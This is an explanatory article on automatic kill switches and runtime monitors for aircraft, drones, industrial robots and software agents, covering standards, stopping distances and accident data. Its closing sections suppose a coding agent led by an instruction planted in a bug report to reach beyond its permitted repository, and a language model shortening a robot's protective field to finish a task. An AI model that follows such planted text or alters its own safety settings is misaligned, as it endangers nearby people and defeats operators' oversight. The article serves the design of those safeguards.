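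The method exists because complex controllers are hard to verify. Commercial aviation's strictest limit is about one failure in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so testing alone can't show that a neural network meets the limit. A monitor is easier to verify because it only has to keep the machine safe, not make it do its job well.

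### A complex controller with a simple one in reserve

The Simplex architecture is a common form of runtime assurance. It has a complex controller that does the work, a fallback controller that only makes the machine safe, a monitor, and a switch that determines which controller's commands reach the motors. In one standard version, the following happens many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
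2. The monitor calculates the position and speed that the machine would have a moment later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine inside the boundary from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

This is safe because the machine starts in a state from which the fallback can save it, and every command either leads to another such state or never reaches the motors. The guarantee holds whether the complex controller is a neural network, a human pilot or a program that an intruder has taken over. Engineers can also replace that controller without verifying the monitor again. But the guarantee depends on the monitor having the right position and an accurate model of the machine, and on the fallback working.

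The monitor can carry out the third step in two ways. Engineers can work out all the safe states in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state is one of them, but this becomes impractical for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre each time. This works better in changing surroundings, although the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

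An automatic kill switch is a Simplex design in which the fallback is a stop and the stop is latched, meaning that it stays in force until a release condition is met, such as a person resetting it. An unlatched system returns control to the complex controller as soon as the machine is back in the safe region. If that controller is faulty, it may steer the machine straight back to the boundary, triggering the fallback again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid switching of this kind can wear out a machine's moving parts.

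### Why the trip line lies inside the boundary

A machine that begins to stop at the boundary will cross it. If a robot travels at speed v, the switch takes time t to act and the brakes slow the robot at a rate a, the distance it needs is

v × t + v² / (2 × a).

A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, travels 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 metres after crossing the trip line before it stops. The designer also has to add the largest likely error in the robot's measured position. If that error is 0.2 metres, the trip line has to be at least 2.8 metres inside the boundary.

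A fixed trip line at that distance would leave the robot only about 32 percent of the floor in a hall measuring 20 metres by 10. A trip line that depends on speed wastes less space, because at half a metre per second the same robot needs less than 0.3 metres to stop, plus an allowance for position error. At 4 metres per second it would need 9.2 metres, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

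Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. A switch that triggers only when the car leaves the constraint set is too late to prevent the crash.

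Stopping distances are harder to control in the air. Suppose a drone is flying level at 10 metres per second, 50 metres above the ground, when a switch cuts its motors. Ignoring drag, it falls for about 3.2 seconds and lands about 32 metres further on. From 120 metres up, it would travel about 49 metres. From 50 metres up but climbing at 5 metres per second, it would travel about 37 metres. The trip line has to allow for the drone's height and vertical speed as well as its speed over the ground, and wind can carry it further.

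*On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (Afman, Franklin and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with three nested volumes of air. The drone it describes was designed to give scientific experiments a few seconds of near-weightlessness by flying up and then falling in a controlled way. The outermost volume is the geofence, which the drone must not leave even if something breaks. Inside it is the "critical volume", the largest region in which cutting the motors at any point would still bring the drone down within the geofence. If the drone leaves the critical volume, a separate termination system cuts the power. The innermost volume is a cone around the planned path. Leaving it only aborts the experiment and sends the drone back to the bottom of the path.

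This way, a small deviation triggers a mild response, and the kill switch handles only the remaining cases. The drone also compares how its control mechanisms move with a model of how they should, and aborts the mission if the two differ too much, so some faults would end the experiment before the drone had strayed. But the volumes were only a design. The drone had hovered, but vibration and other mechanical problems had prevented any microgravity flights.

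### Altering commands instead of switching controllers

A switch to the fallback controller is abrupt, and it interrupts useful work. Control barrier functions offer a gentler alternative. A barrier function gives each state of the machine a safety margin h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter then lets through any command that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

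where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin can shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If the proposed command breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

For example, let h be the warehouse robot's distance from the trip line, let α be 0.5 per second, and ignore delays. The robot's speed towards the line, in metres per second, can then be at most half its distance from the line in metres. If the controller commands 2 metres per second towards the line, the filter leaves that command unchanged until the robot is 4 metres away. The filter then slows the robot to 1 metre per second at 2 metres and to 10 centimetres per second at 20 centimetres, so the robot never quite reaches the line. It can still drive alongside the line at full speed. A larger α would let the robot approach faster, but would require harder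 braking than the 1 metre per second squared that its brakes can provide.

The filter's disadvantage as a kill switch is that it leaves the complex controller running. If that controller is faulty, the robot could push towards the same doorway all day without leaving its hall, and the controller would still decide how to stack pallets. A designer could combine the two methods by keeping a CUSUM-style running total of the filter's corrections and shutting the robot down when the total gets too high.

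### Tests with a fighter jet, drones and simulated cars

The most demanding published test of a barrier-function method used a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62 VISTA. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, doesn't search for the closest safe command. It mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's, giving

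(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command.

The fallback is a level 180-degree turn away from the boundary. The system continually simulates this turn and finds the smallest safety margin along it. The weight λ is close to 0 when that margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero, so control passes gradually from the pilot to the fallback.

A human pilot tried to break the aircraft's limits, which included a geofence, a minimum and maximum altitude, and a cap on acceleration. In one test, the pilot flew straight at the geofence, and the system turned the aircraft to fly parallel to it. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden airspace, but the aircraft stayed parallel. In another test, the pilot made repeated attempts over 10 minutes. The aircraft did not cross the geofence or the altitude limits in any of the 14 tests.

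The aircraft did slightly exceed the acceleration limits, by fractions of a g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). The designers had capped the command instead of the aircraft's response, which was less smooth than their model predicted. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the fallback. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the cap a little lower, which amounts to moving the trip line inwards.

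These results are good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft with a pilot who isn't cooperating, but they can't establish how often it would fail. Even if the 14 tests had been independent repeats of a single trial, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. A learning system might also try many more combinations of commands than a pilot can in five flights. Singletary runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for robots, so independent tests would be useful.

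NASA's Safeguard unit, which engineers at the agency described in 2016, is closer to a kill switch. It sits on a drone but works independently of the autopilot. It checks whether the drone is staying inside permitted areas, outside forbidden ones, and within height and speed limits, and it can warn the operator or end the flight. Its designers gave it few functions so that they could verify each one. They also planned for position sources other than GPS, because a monitor that relies on the autopilot's only receiver will have the same position errors.

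Geofences for road vehicles have less room for error, because a car may be only a few metres from the edge of its permitted area. In *PCARNN–DCBF*, Yu and Scheidegger (2025) tested a barrier-function filter on an electric Audi and a petrol Lincoln in the CARLA driving simulator. The filter predicts whether the car will cross the boundary and makes the smallest braking or steering change that should keep it inside. The prediction combines the standard equations for a car's motion with corrections from a neural network.

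They scored each version from 0 to 1 by combining the accuracy of its decisions to intervene with the share of correct interventions that kept the car inside. The best version scored 0.935 on the Audi with both braking and steering, and intervened in 6.6 percent of the cases where no intervention was needed. With the standard equations alone, the score was 0.850. Given how the score is calculated, up to 6.5 percent of the best version's correct interventions may have failed to keep the car inside.

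When the filter could only brake, its best score in the comparison of designs was 0.640, although a different type of braking controller reached 0.806. A car moving too fast to stop before the edge may still have room to turn, but most kill switches can only stop a machine. Steering needs clear space to one side, though, and after a serious fault in the car a controlled stop may be the only safe choice. All these figures come from a simulator, so they don't reflect how real tyres behave on a wet road.

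### Ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has a much longer record in service. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, mainly to protect pilots who become disoriented or lose consciousness. The boundary in this case is the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path would come within a safety buffer above the terrain, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

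In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost 9 g. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under 10 seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By 2024, the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, had credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s.

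The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system must not put the aircraft into an uncontrollable state or act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it or turn it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulled up with no collision in prospect, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection against crashes.

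The designers needed a measurable definition of interference. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The researchers compared these moments with the last instant at which the automatic manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an activation less than 1.5 seconds before that instant wouldn't be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The system therefore has a window of 1.5 seconds in which to activate. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time, so an error of a few hundred metres in its predicted path could cause a false trip or a crash.

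Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew that it was 98 percent reliable, but a pilot can't learn from that figure, or from a count of saves, how many of the errors are false activations. The system records data on every activation, so investigators can judge each one afterwards by extending the recorded path to see whether it meets the ground, although they can't be certain that the pilot wouldn't have pulled up in time.

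Unlike most kill switches, Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground, so doing nothing is usually safer when a pilot is on board. A heartbeat system instead stops the machine when the signal is lost, which suits a warehouse robot because it can usually stand still safely.

### Wrong positions, old maps and dangerous stops

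A geofence works only if the machine measures its own position correctly. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) describes how tall buildings, mobile-phone towers and solar flares can disturb a drone's GPS receiver or compass. Someone can also jam the GPS signal, which leaves the drone without a position, or send a fake signal that gives it a false one. A false position is worse for a geofence, because the drone can be far outside its permitted area while the switch calculates that it is inside, whereas a lost signal at least indicates that something is wrong.

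The switch can then use the drone's top speed to calculate how long it can wait. If the drone is 60 metres from its trip line and can fly at 10 metres per second, it could reach the line in as little as 6 seconds. The switch has to recover a reliable position within that time or act without one. Motion sensors can extend the wait by tracking the drone's movements, but their errors build up.

Many drones respond to a lost connection or a low battery by flying back to their take-off point, but this can fail too. An owner who takes off before the drone has saved its new "home" position may see it head for the previous one, possibly several states away. Afman and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report of a poll of 774 owners of one popular drone. Nearly a third had experienced a "fly-away", in which the drone flew off out of their control, and 122 never saw their drones again. People who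 had lost a drone may have been more likely to answer, so the true proportion could be lower. One of the researchers' drones once accelerated upwards without any command from its pilot, then drifted about 100 yards before its battery ran down and it fell into an empty field. Its flight software was working normally, so a switch triggered only by software faults might not have tripped.

Even with an accurate position, a kill switch can fail if its map is wrong. Yu and Scheidegger list outdated maps among the causes of geofence breaches, along with slow drift in a vehicle's estimated position. If a warehouse moves a wall by a metre and nobody updates the robot's map, the robot may be in the next room while the switch still registers it as inside its permitted area. Auto GCAS also depends on a terrain map, so its requirements specify how detailed and accurate that map must be.

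Sometimes two boundaries require different actions. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system with separate monitors might avoid the ground first, as a human pilot would, and cross the geofence while doing so. A single monitor covering both hazards might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more to develop and be harder to verify.

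Stopping a machine can also be dangerous, as when a drone falls out of the air. According to Afman and colleagues, France limits the energy with which a drone may hit the ground to 69 joules. Ignoring drag, a 2.5-kilogram drone reaches that energy after falling less than 3 metres and has about 18 times as much after falling 50 metres. Afman and colleagues therefore recommend choosing how to stop a drone based on where it is flying. A kill switch used over empty fields can keep a drone from drifting into a nearby schoolyard, but a drone over a crowd might need wings so that it can glide away. A parachute slows the fall but needs height to open, and the wind can carry the drone a long way.

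One proposal uses small blades to cut a drone's propellers shorter. The drone can then no longer stay up, even at full throttle, but it may keep enough lift to steer as it comes down. Nobody can resume the flight without fitting new propellers. The design was only a proof of concept.

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its safe state has to be a pattern of movement, such as circling at a fixed height. A car may be safe if it halts at the side of the road, but not in a fast lane, where the driver behind has to react. Geofences also don't detect people inside the permitted area, so robots that work near people need a different kind of protective stop.

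### When the boundary is a permission

The physical tests support the claim that a simple device can keep a machine inside an area on a map, whatever commands its main controller gives, if the machine's position is known, the model of its movement is good and it has enough room to stop or turn. The F-16 tests are especially useful evidence because the pilot was trying to leave the area and the device did not need any information about the pilot's reasons.

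Much of this success depends on physical limits on how fast a machine can move. A robot moving at 2 metres per second can't travel more than 0.6 metres in 0.3 seconds unless it speeds up, so a monitor can detect it approaching the edge. A software agent has no comparable limit. One call to a cloud provider can take it from a harmless file to a live database, as happened at PocketOS, and the earlier calls may give no warning. There is nowhere to put an inner trip line, so the switch has to check each call before it runs.

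The Simplex procedure includes such a check, but it relies on predicting what a command will do. A few equations give a good prediction for a drone. The effect of a program that an agent has just written may depend on files it reads while running, and there may be no reliable way to find out except to run it. Engineers can do this in an isolated copy of the system, if the copy behaves like the original.

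Position is also less definite for software. A robot is in one place, which a second sensor can confirm, but an agent may act through several accounts and helper programs at once. A password may also give it access to storage that nobody remembered to put on the list. An administrator, or an agent with the right password, can change a permission in seconds, whereas walls seldom move. Tests of geofences can't show whether a list of network addresses and accounts is complete.

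Software has no momentum, so a switch can block a command or pause an agent between two commands without any braking distance. There is also no risk that a paused agent will fall on someone.

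## Stopping machines before they injure people

A robot can crush a person without leaving its permitted area. To prevent this, safety engineers limit four quantities that sensors can measure: the distance between the robot and a person, the robot's speed, and the force and pressure of any contact. These limits avoid most disputes over what counts as harm, but they cover only injuries from a machine hitting or squeezing someone.

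The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The latest edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) includes most of the rules for robots that share a space with people, which were previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition has been a harmonised standard in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the safety requirements it covers.

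Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. For example, a light arm that is safe when holding a sponge may be dangerous when holding a knife.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and restarting

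An emergency stop needs a person to trigger it, usually by pressing a red button. A protective stop is an automatic kill switch because a sensor triggers it, for example when someone walks through a light beam at the entrance to a robot's cell. The emergency stop has to end every hazardous function of the machine, while the protective stop has to end only those its sensor guards against.

The protective stop also has to be more reliable than the emergency stop. IBF Solutions reports that by default it has to reach performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The emergency stop has to reach level c, which allows up to three. A dangerous failure is a fault that would keep the stop from working when needed. A factory running 100 robots day and night at the limit for level d would average slightly less than one such failure a year. The higher requirement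 makes sense because workers rely on the protective stop every time they approach the robot, whereas the emergency stop button is a backup that works only if someone notices the danger and reaches it in time.

The 2025 edition also requires a "normal stop" for uses such as the end of a shift, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an ordinary off switch.

An emergency stop has to cut the power to the motors, either immediately or after the machine has braked. A protective stop can leave the motors powered as long as a separate safety function checks that the robot isn't moving. The robot can then resume quickly, but the safety of anyone next to it depends on that check.

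Restarting needs its own rules, because a machine that starts up again can kill someone who went in to see why it stopped. After an emergency stop, a person has to release the button by hand. Releasing it must only allow a separate start command, not start the machine. After someone has entered a fenced cell, a worker has to check that the cell is empty, press a reset button that nobody can reach from inside, and then start the robot. A robot can restart by itself only where its sensors would detect anyone still in danger. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues built such a system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2012). It used laser scanners to track people and sent the robot a stop or restart command depending on how far away they were.

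### Stopping before a person arrives

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before a walking person reaches it. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe the monitors as external observer systems, so this safeguard can be separate from the robot's own controller. The minimum distance is

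v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and S_s is how far it moves while stopping. C allows for how far a person can reach into the monitored space before the sensor detects them, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it has to assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

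Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The table compares this with the same robot braking equally hard from 0.25 metres per second, the highest speed that the 2025 edition allows for its "reduced speed" function.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 0.28 m |
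| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Total before C and Z | 0.89 m | 0.31 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so a faster reaction or shorter stopping time reduces it by limiting how far both the person and the robot travel. Slowing the robot in advance also lets people come much closer before it has to stop. Many workplaces therefore have three zones around the robot. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes them as green for full speed, yellow for reduced speed and red for a stop.

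The allowance C can be larger than all the other terms combined. A scanner that monitors a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the floor detects a person's legs, but their hands may be well in front of their legs. For such a scanner, the related standard ISO 13855 adds 1.12 metres, so the distance in the example grows from 0.89 to about 2 metres.

Published examples can understate the distance needed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a commercial arm, the UR10e, before adding C or the error in the person's position. It assumes that the arm moves at 5 metres per second and stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. But an arm that brakes steadily from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres. The paper also assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, which covers only the robot's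 controller. A camera system that took another 0.1 seconds to detect a person would add 0.66 metres.

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) measured the distances between points on a person's body and points on the robot instead of drawing one zone around the robot's base. In a test, the robot slowed when the person came within 1.58 metres and stopped when their head came within 0.85 metres. Measuring between points restricted the robot less than a single zone and allowed different limits for different body parts, but an object blocking the camera's view could make the system misjudge where the person was.

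The formula also fails if people move faster than expected. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the example robot takes to react and stop, so a separation of 0.89 metres would not be enough.

### Limits on force and pressure

Some jobs require a person and a robot to work so closely that keeping them apart is impractical. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot bumps a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps a body part that can't.

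ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for 29 places on the body. The force limit for clamping is 65 newtons for the face, 140 for the chest and the hand, and 220 for the thigh. Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object. The limits for brief impacts are twice as high, except for the face and skull, where the specification sets no higher limit. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps the values and adds a requirement for a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

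The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small probe against 100 healthy adults, increasing the pressure until it began to hurt. The specification set each limit at the 75th percentile, so roughly three-quarters of the volunteers would have felt pain at that pressure. The limits are therefore meant to prevent injury, and people may still find contact unpleasant. Pain thresholds in healthy adults are weak evidence about children or frail people, but ISO excludes workplaces open to the public. The force limits came from a review of earlier research.

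Force and pressure need separate limits because the pressure a given force exerts depends on the shape of the surface making contact. A push of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of padding exerts 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through an edge of 0.1 square centimetres exerts 1,000, several times the limit for any part of the hand.

To turn a force limit F into a speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the collision, the highest permitted speed is

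F / √(k × μ),

where μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the formula gives about 0.63 metres per second for an impact with the chest and 1.4 for a hand that is free to move. If the hand is against a table, the limit falls to about 0.16, because the hand can't move away and the lower force limit applies. A designer who can't rule out clamping therefore has to make the robot very slow.

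A force sensor can trigger a protective stop only after contact has begun. At 0.63 metres per second, a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds moves another 6 centimetres before it starts braking. The speed limit therefore has to keep the force of the first impact acceptable, while the stop prevents the robot from continuing to push.

The company that installs the robot also has to measure the forces and pressures, using a device with springs and damping material in place of a human body. Hartmann and colleagues note that the choice of test points depends on the tester's experience, so the measurements can miss the worst collision.

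### Mobile robots

A mobile robot's monitored zone has to move with it. Under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, a robot can use a laser scanner that triggers a stop when something enters a set area in its path. This area, called the protective field, has to cover the robot's stopping distance, so it grows with speed. The warehouse robot from the previous section needs 2.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but only 0.8 metres from 1 metre per second. The scanner switches between fields as the speed changes, so that a slow robot in a narrow aisle doesn't stop for people it could easily avoid. It also switches as the robot turns, because a field pointing straight ahead would miss a person just around a corner.

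The trucks' tests use stationary cylinders in place of people. A field based only on the truck's stopping distance doesn't allow for someone walking towards the truck. In the 2.3 seconds that the warehouse robot takes to react and stop from 2 metres per second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 3.7 metres. A scanner near the floor can also miss an overhanging shelf or a hand reaching down from above. If the truck carries a robot arm, the arm needs its own protection, and Part 2 of ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hazards of moving the arm on a vehicle.

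### Records of deaths and injuries

Accident records suggest that the greatest danger comes when people go near a robot to fix something. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths by searching a national census of fatal workplace injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then reading each case. In 32 of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise touched the victim. In 24 of the 41 (58.5 percent), the description mentioned maintenance, most often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. Layne gives no figure for deaths in which someone had bypassed a safeguard.

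The share of deaths involving maintenance rose from 42 percent in the first half of the period to 73 percent in the second. But descriptions of deaths became longer from 2011, so the rise may partly reflect better recording. The search would also have missed any death whose description contained none of the search terms.

Several of the investigated deaths show how a stop can fail to protect people. In 1979, a robot arm that fetched parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker. The robot continued working, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. In 1984, a die-casting operator entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* reports that the robot's rear end trapped him against a steel safety bar, three weeks after he took a week-long training course. In another case, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker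 who was removing debris from it.

A worker can prevent this kind of restart with lockout, which means cutting the power and padlocking the switch so nobody can turn it back on. Layne recommends lockout for all non-routine work on traditional industrial robots. A sensor that normally triggers a protective stop offers less protection during this work, because the worker may already be inside the area it guards or may be repairing the sensor itself.

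Korean injury records show a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 using government statistics and investigation reports. Of these, 43 percent happened during maintenance, and another 46 percent happened during operation but involved unusual jobs, such as removing foreign material without properly stopping the robot. Lee, Shin and Lim attribute many accidents to workload and tight deadlines, which give workers a reason to avoid a stop that takes a long time to reset.

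Contact sensors also need to detect small body parts. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator, calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities, and for measures to reduce finger amputations.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, with three reviewers checking each description. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period, while worldwide robot installations rose. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from the claims whether better stops were responsible. None of these records includes accidents that a stop prevented, so they are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they work.

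### When cutting the power is dangerous

An arm holding a heavy part may drop it, or sag under its weight, if the power fails. Designers often fit brakes that springs hold closed and electricity holds open, so a power cut locks the arm in place. The gripper must also keep its hold without power, which for a vacuum gripper requires a valve or a reserve of vacuum. The 2025 edition of the standard requires the arm to stay in a safe position during a power failure and addresses the dangers of gravity and stored energy. But locking an arm that has pinned someone keeps them pinned, so rescuers also need a way to move it without power.

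Balancing robots can't rely on brakes alone. A two-legged humanoid that loses power while standing is likely to fall over. If it is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and falls like a rigid pole, its head will hit the ground at about 7 metres per second. The fall will release about 500 joules, roughly seven times the energy that France allows for a drone hitting the ground. It could hurt anyone within about 1.7 metres, however quickly the switch worked.

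It might be safer for the humanoid to kneel or sit before it loses power. If this took 2 seconds, a person could walk 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot would need to start while people were still some distance away. It would also need working motors and balance software throughout. A fault in that software could both make a stop necessary and prevent the robot from stopping safely. A separate, simpler balance controller would help, as in the runtime assurance systems used on aircraft, but a broken leg joint could leave both controllers unable to balance the robot.

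Existing standards leave a gap for humanoid robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 3691-4 excludes industrial robots that balance actively, that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. As of June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which could still change. Novanta, a supplier helping to write the standard, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover how to stop a humanoid in a home.

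China may be further ahead. The trade publication Robot Today describes it as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoid robots. However, the publication also says the standard certifies a robot's intelligence, which is different from certifying that the robot can stop safely.

### Harm without contact

A robot can injure people without touching them. It may spray solvent, splash molten metal or damage a worker's hearing over several years. Part 2 of ISO 10218 doesn't cover noise, hazardous radiation or the handling of dangerous loads such as acids, so designers need other standards and sensors for these hazards. In the Ohio claims, 20.6 percent of injuries came from overexertion and similar strain, such as from lifting parts or loading a machine repeatedly. A protective stop would have prevented few of these injuries, because the robot may have been working as intended.

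A robot's work can also hurt someone later, as when pallets it stacked badly fall. If a robot leaves a bolt loose in a car's brakes, its distance from people, speed and contact forces would all have been normal while it worked.

### When a language model chooses the tasks

Industrial robots usually repeat tasks that people have checked in advance. The 2025 edition treats the task program as part of the application, so an assessment applies to a particular combination of robot, tool, workpiece and program. If a language model chooses the tasks, it can create combinations that nobody has assessed.

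A separation monitor that measures distances directly will still stop the robot when a person comes too close, whatever the model commands. But the stopping distance may be wrong if the model directs the robot to pick up a heavier load. A robot that passed every pressure test with its rounded gripper could also fail when holding something sharp, such as a screwdriver. The designers could limit the model to tools and loads they have tested, or assume the worst case and run the robot more slowly for every task.

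The model must also be unable to change the safety settings. Otherwise it could shorten a protective field to finish a delivery, even with no goal of hurting anyone. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires protection against unauthorised changes to these settings, including checksums, short codes that show whether data have changed. This helps only if the model doesn't have the password or another authorised way to change the settings.

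Even with all of these protections, a household robot told to "clean everything" could mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. It could do so slowly and gently while everyone was in another room. A gas detector could stop the robot once chlorine had begun to form, but preventing the reaction would require checking the task itself before the robot poured the second liquid.

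## How a remote shutdown reaches a software agent

A stop order for a software agent may have to reach several computers, some owned by other companies, whereas a robot's protective stop only has to reach the motors of one machine. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example runs on its company's server and calls a language model that another firm hosts. It has a token (a piece of data that works like a temporary password) for the repository, and another that lets it buy computing time from a cloud provider. It has also started two helper agents to run tests.

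An outsider then plants an instruction in a bug report, and the agent tries to open a second repository, which is outside its permitted area. All the agent's requests pass through a server called a gateway, which detects the attempt and issues a stop order.

### Six things to halt

The order has to halt all of the following:

- The running process, which is the program that carries out the agent's commands. Many servers restart a failed program automatically, so the order also has to prevent a restart.
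- The agent's credentials, meaning the tokens, keys and open sessions that give it access to other systems. Anyone who has copied a token can go on using it after the process ends.
- Its network access. Closing the gateway blocks new requests even if the process is still running, as long as the agent has no other route out.
- The model service it calls. Without the model the agent can't choose new actions, but a script it has already started can keep running.
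- The agents it has started, which may run on other machines with credentials of their own.
- The instructions it has already sent, such as an order to a supplier or a job scheduled for midnight. Other systems now hold these and need nothing more from the agent.

Ending the process may not stop an action the agent has already requested from another system. Suppose the agent tells a payment company at 2 p.m. to pay $400 for extra servers, and payments take a minute to go through. A stop order ends the process ten seconds later, but the $400 still leaves the account at 2:01 because the instruction is in the payment company's queue. Revoking the agent's token may not stop the payment either, if the company checked the token only when it accepted the instruction. The switch has to send a separate cancellation, which works only if the company allows cancellations and receives this one before 2:01.

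The agent's owner could avoid this race by holding every payment for five minutes in a queue that the agent can't change. The stop order could then delete the payment before it left the company. Small payments could skip the queue, up to a daily total that the company could afford to lose.

Within a single company's software, work can also continue after the agent stops. According to a post on the website of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office tasks, administrators should end any agent-message jobs still running and then cancel execution plans stuck "in progress".

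A shutdown order can easily miss helper agents. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft from an identity-management project, not the turbine insurer of the same name, gives this as one reason why agents are harder to cut off than people or ordinary programs. When the order comes, an agent may be partway through a task and have delegated its powers to others, so the switch needs a current list of helpers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries wrote together in May 2026, recommends that operators keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it. The agencies also want each delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. That record would let a switch trace helpers from the agent that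 started them.

### Delays along the way

*What is an Agentic Kill Switch?*, published by the access-management software company JumpCloud, describes an agent that starts making 1,000 unauthorised file requests a second. In this example, a person or an automatic rule triggers the switch, and the shutdown order reaches every gateway, identity provider and tool server at the same time. Real systems are unlikely to be so well synchronised, and a tool server that receives the order five seconds late could handle another 5,000 requests.

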